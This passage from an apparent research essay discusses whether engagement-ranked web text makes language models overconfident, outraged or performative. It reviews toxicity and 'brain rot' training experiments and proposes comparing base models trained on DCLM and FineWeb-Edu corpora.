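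so a penalty of one point would make it sensible to answer only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of three points only above 75%.

Confident web text could still make a well-calibrated model's answers sound overconfident, because the probabilities inside a model are separate from the wording of its answers. Suppose half of the websites that mention a bridge state flatly that it opened in 1912, and the other half state flatly that it opened in 1913. A well-calibrated base model would give each year a probability of 50%, but it would write either year without a "perhaps", because that is how the websites put it.

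If voting and ranking removed hedges from the web, the effect would appear in the model's wording, which calibration scores for short answers don't measure. A better test would be to train two models on text that differs only in its hedges, then count the hedges in their free writing and compare the counts with each model's accuracy. Until somebody does that, post-training is the better-supported explanation for a model's overconfident probabilities, and the source of its confident phrasing is unsettled.

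### Outrage and performance before post-training

For outrage and performative style, base models should provide the clearest evidence, because post-training may hide whatever tone the corpus taught. But a base model has no single tone. It continues a comment thread in the style of a comment thread and an encyclopedia article in the style of an encyclopedia. In a simplified form, the chance that it writes something outraged is

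P(outrage) = sum over registers of P(register) × P(outrage | register)

How often a model writes outraged text depends on how often it writes in each register and how often text in that register is outraged. The mix of training text affects both when there is no prompt, but if a prompt fixes the register, only the second matters much. As an invented example, suppose 30% of forum text and 1% of all other text is outraged. If forums grow from 5% to 10% of the corpus, outrage in unprompted writing rises from 2.5% to 3.9%. But if a user starts an encyclopedia article, the model should continue it as calmly as before.

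If engagement ranking adds more forum threads to a corpus, it mainly affects what a model writes unprompted. If it makes the threads angrier, or leads newspaper columnists to write more angrily, it also changes what the model writes when somebody asks for a forum post or a column. Researchers who count outrage only in unprompted samples could easily confuse the two effects.

The toxicity experiments show that base models pick up tone from their training text. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, adding 10% 4chan posts to the training text raised the toxicity score by 15 points. But toxicity scores don't capture polite outrage, and nobody appears to have counted outrage in the free writing of base models trained on text with different levels of engagement. The ranking audits, such as the one by Milli and colleagues, measured what people saw on Twitter, so they can't show whether outrage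 reaches the models.

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* reports the closest experiment on performative text. In a second version of the test, the researchers ignored engagement and had a language model label tweets as junk if they contained clickbait, exaggerated claims, boasts about a perfect life or similar features. These labels agreed with human judgments 76% of the time. Llama's reasoning score was 67.7 after training on junk alone and 76.6 after training on high-quality tweets. The loss disappeared when 20% of the tweets were high-quality and 80% were junk, with a score of 77.6.

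The personality scores changed in no consistent direction. Llama scored higher on psychopathy after clickbait than after high-quality tweets (46.1 compared with 25.8), but it scored slightly lower on narcissism and became more agreeable. None of these tests shows whether the model had started to write clickbait, which is the most obvious effect to check for.

Researchers could use existing models to test whether differences between corpora reach a model's writing. DCLM's classifier favours comment threads, while FineWeb-Edu's rejects most of them, and both teams trained models on the text they selected. Researchers could give base models from each corpus the same neutral openings, such as the first line of a blog post or a headline about a local election, and have people rate hundreds of continuations for outrage, certainty and signs of performing for an audience. Repeating the test after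 giving the models identical post-training would show how much of any difference survives. The two corpora differ in many ways besides popularity, so a difference in tone wouldn't show that engagement ranking caused it.
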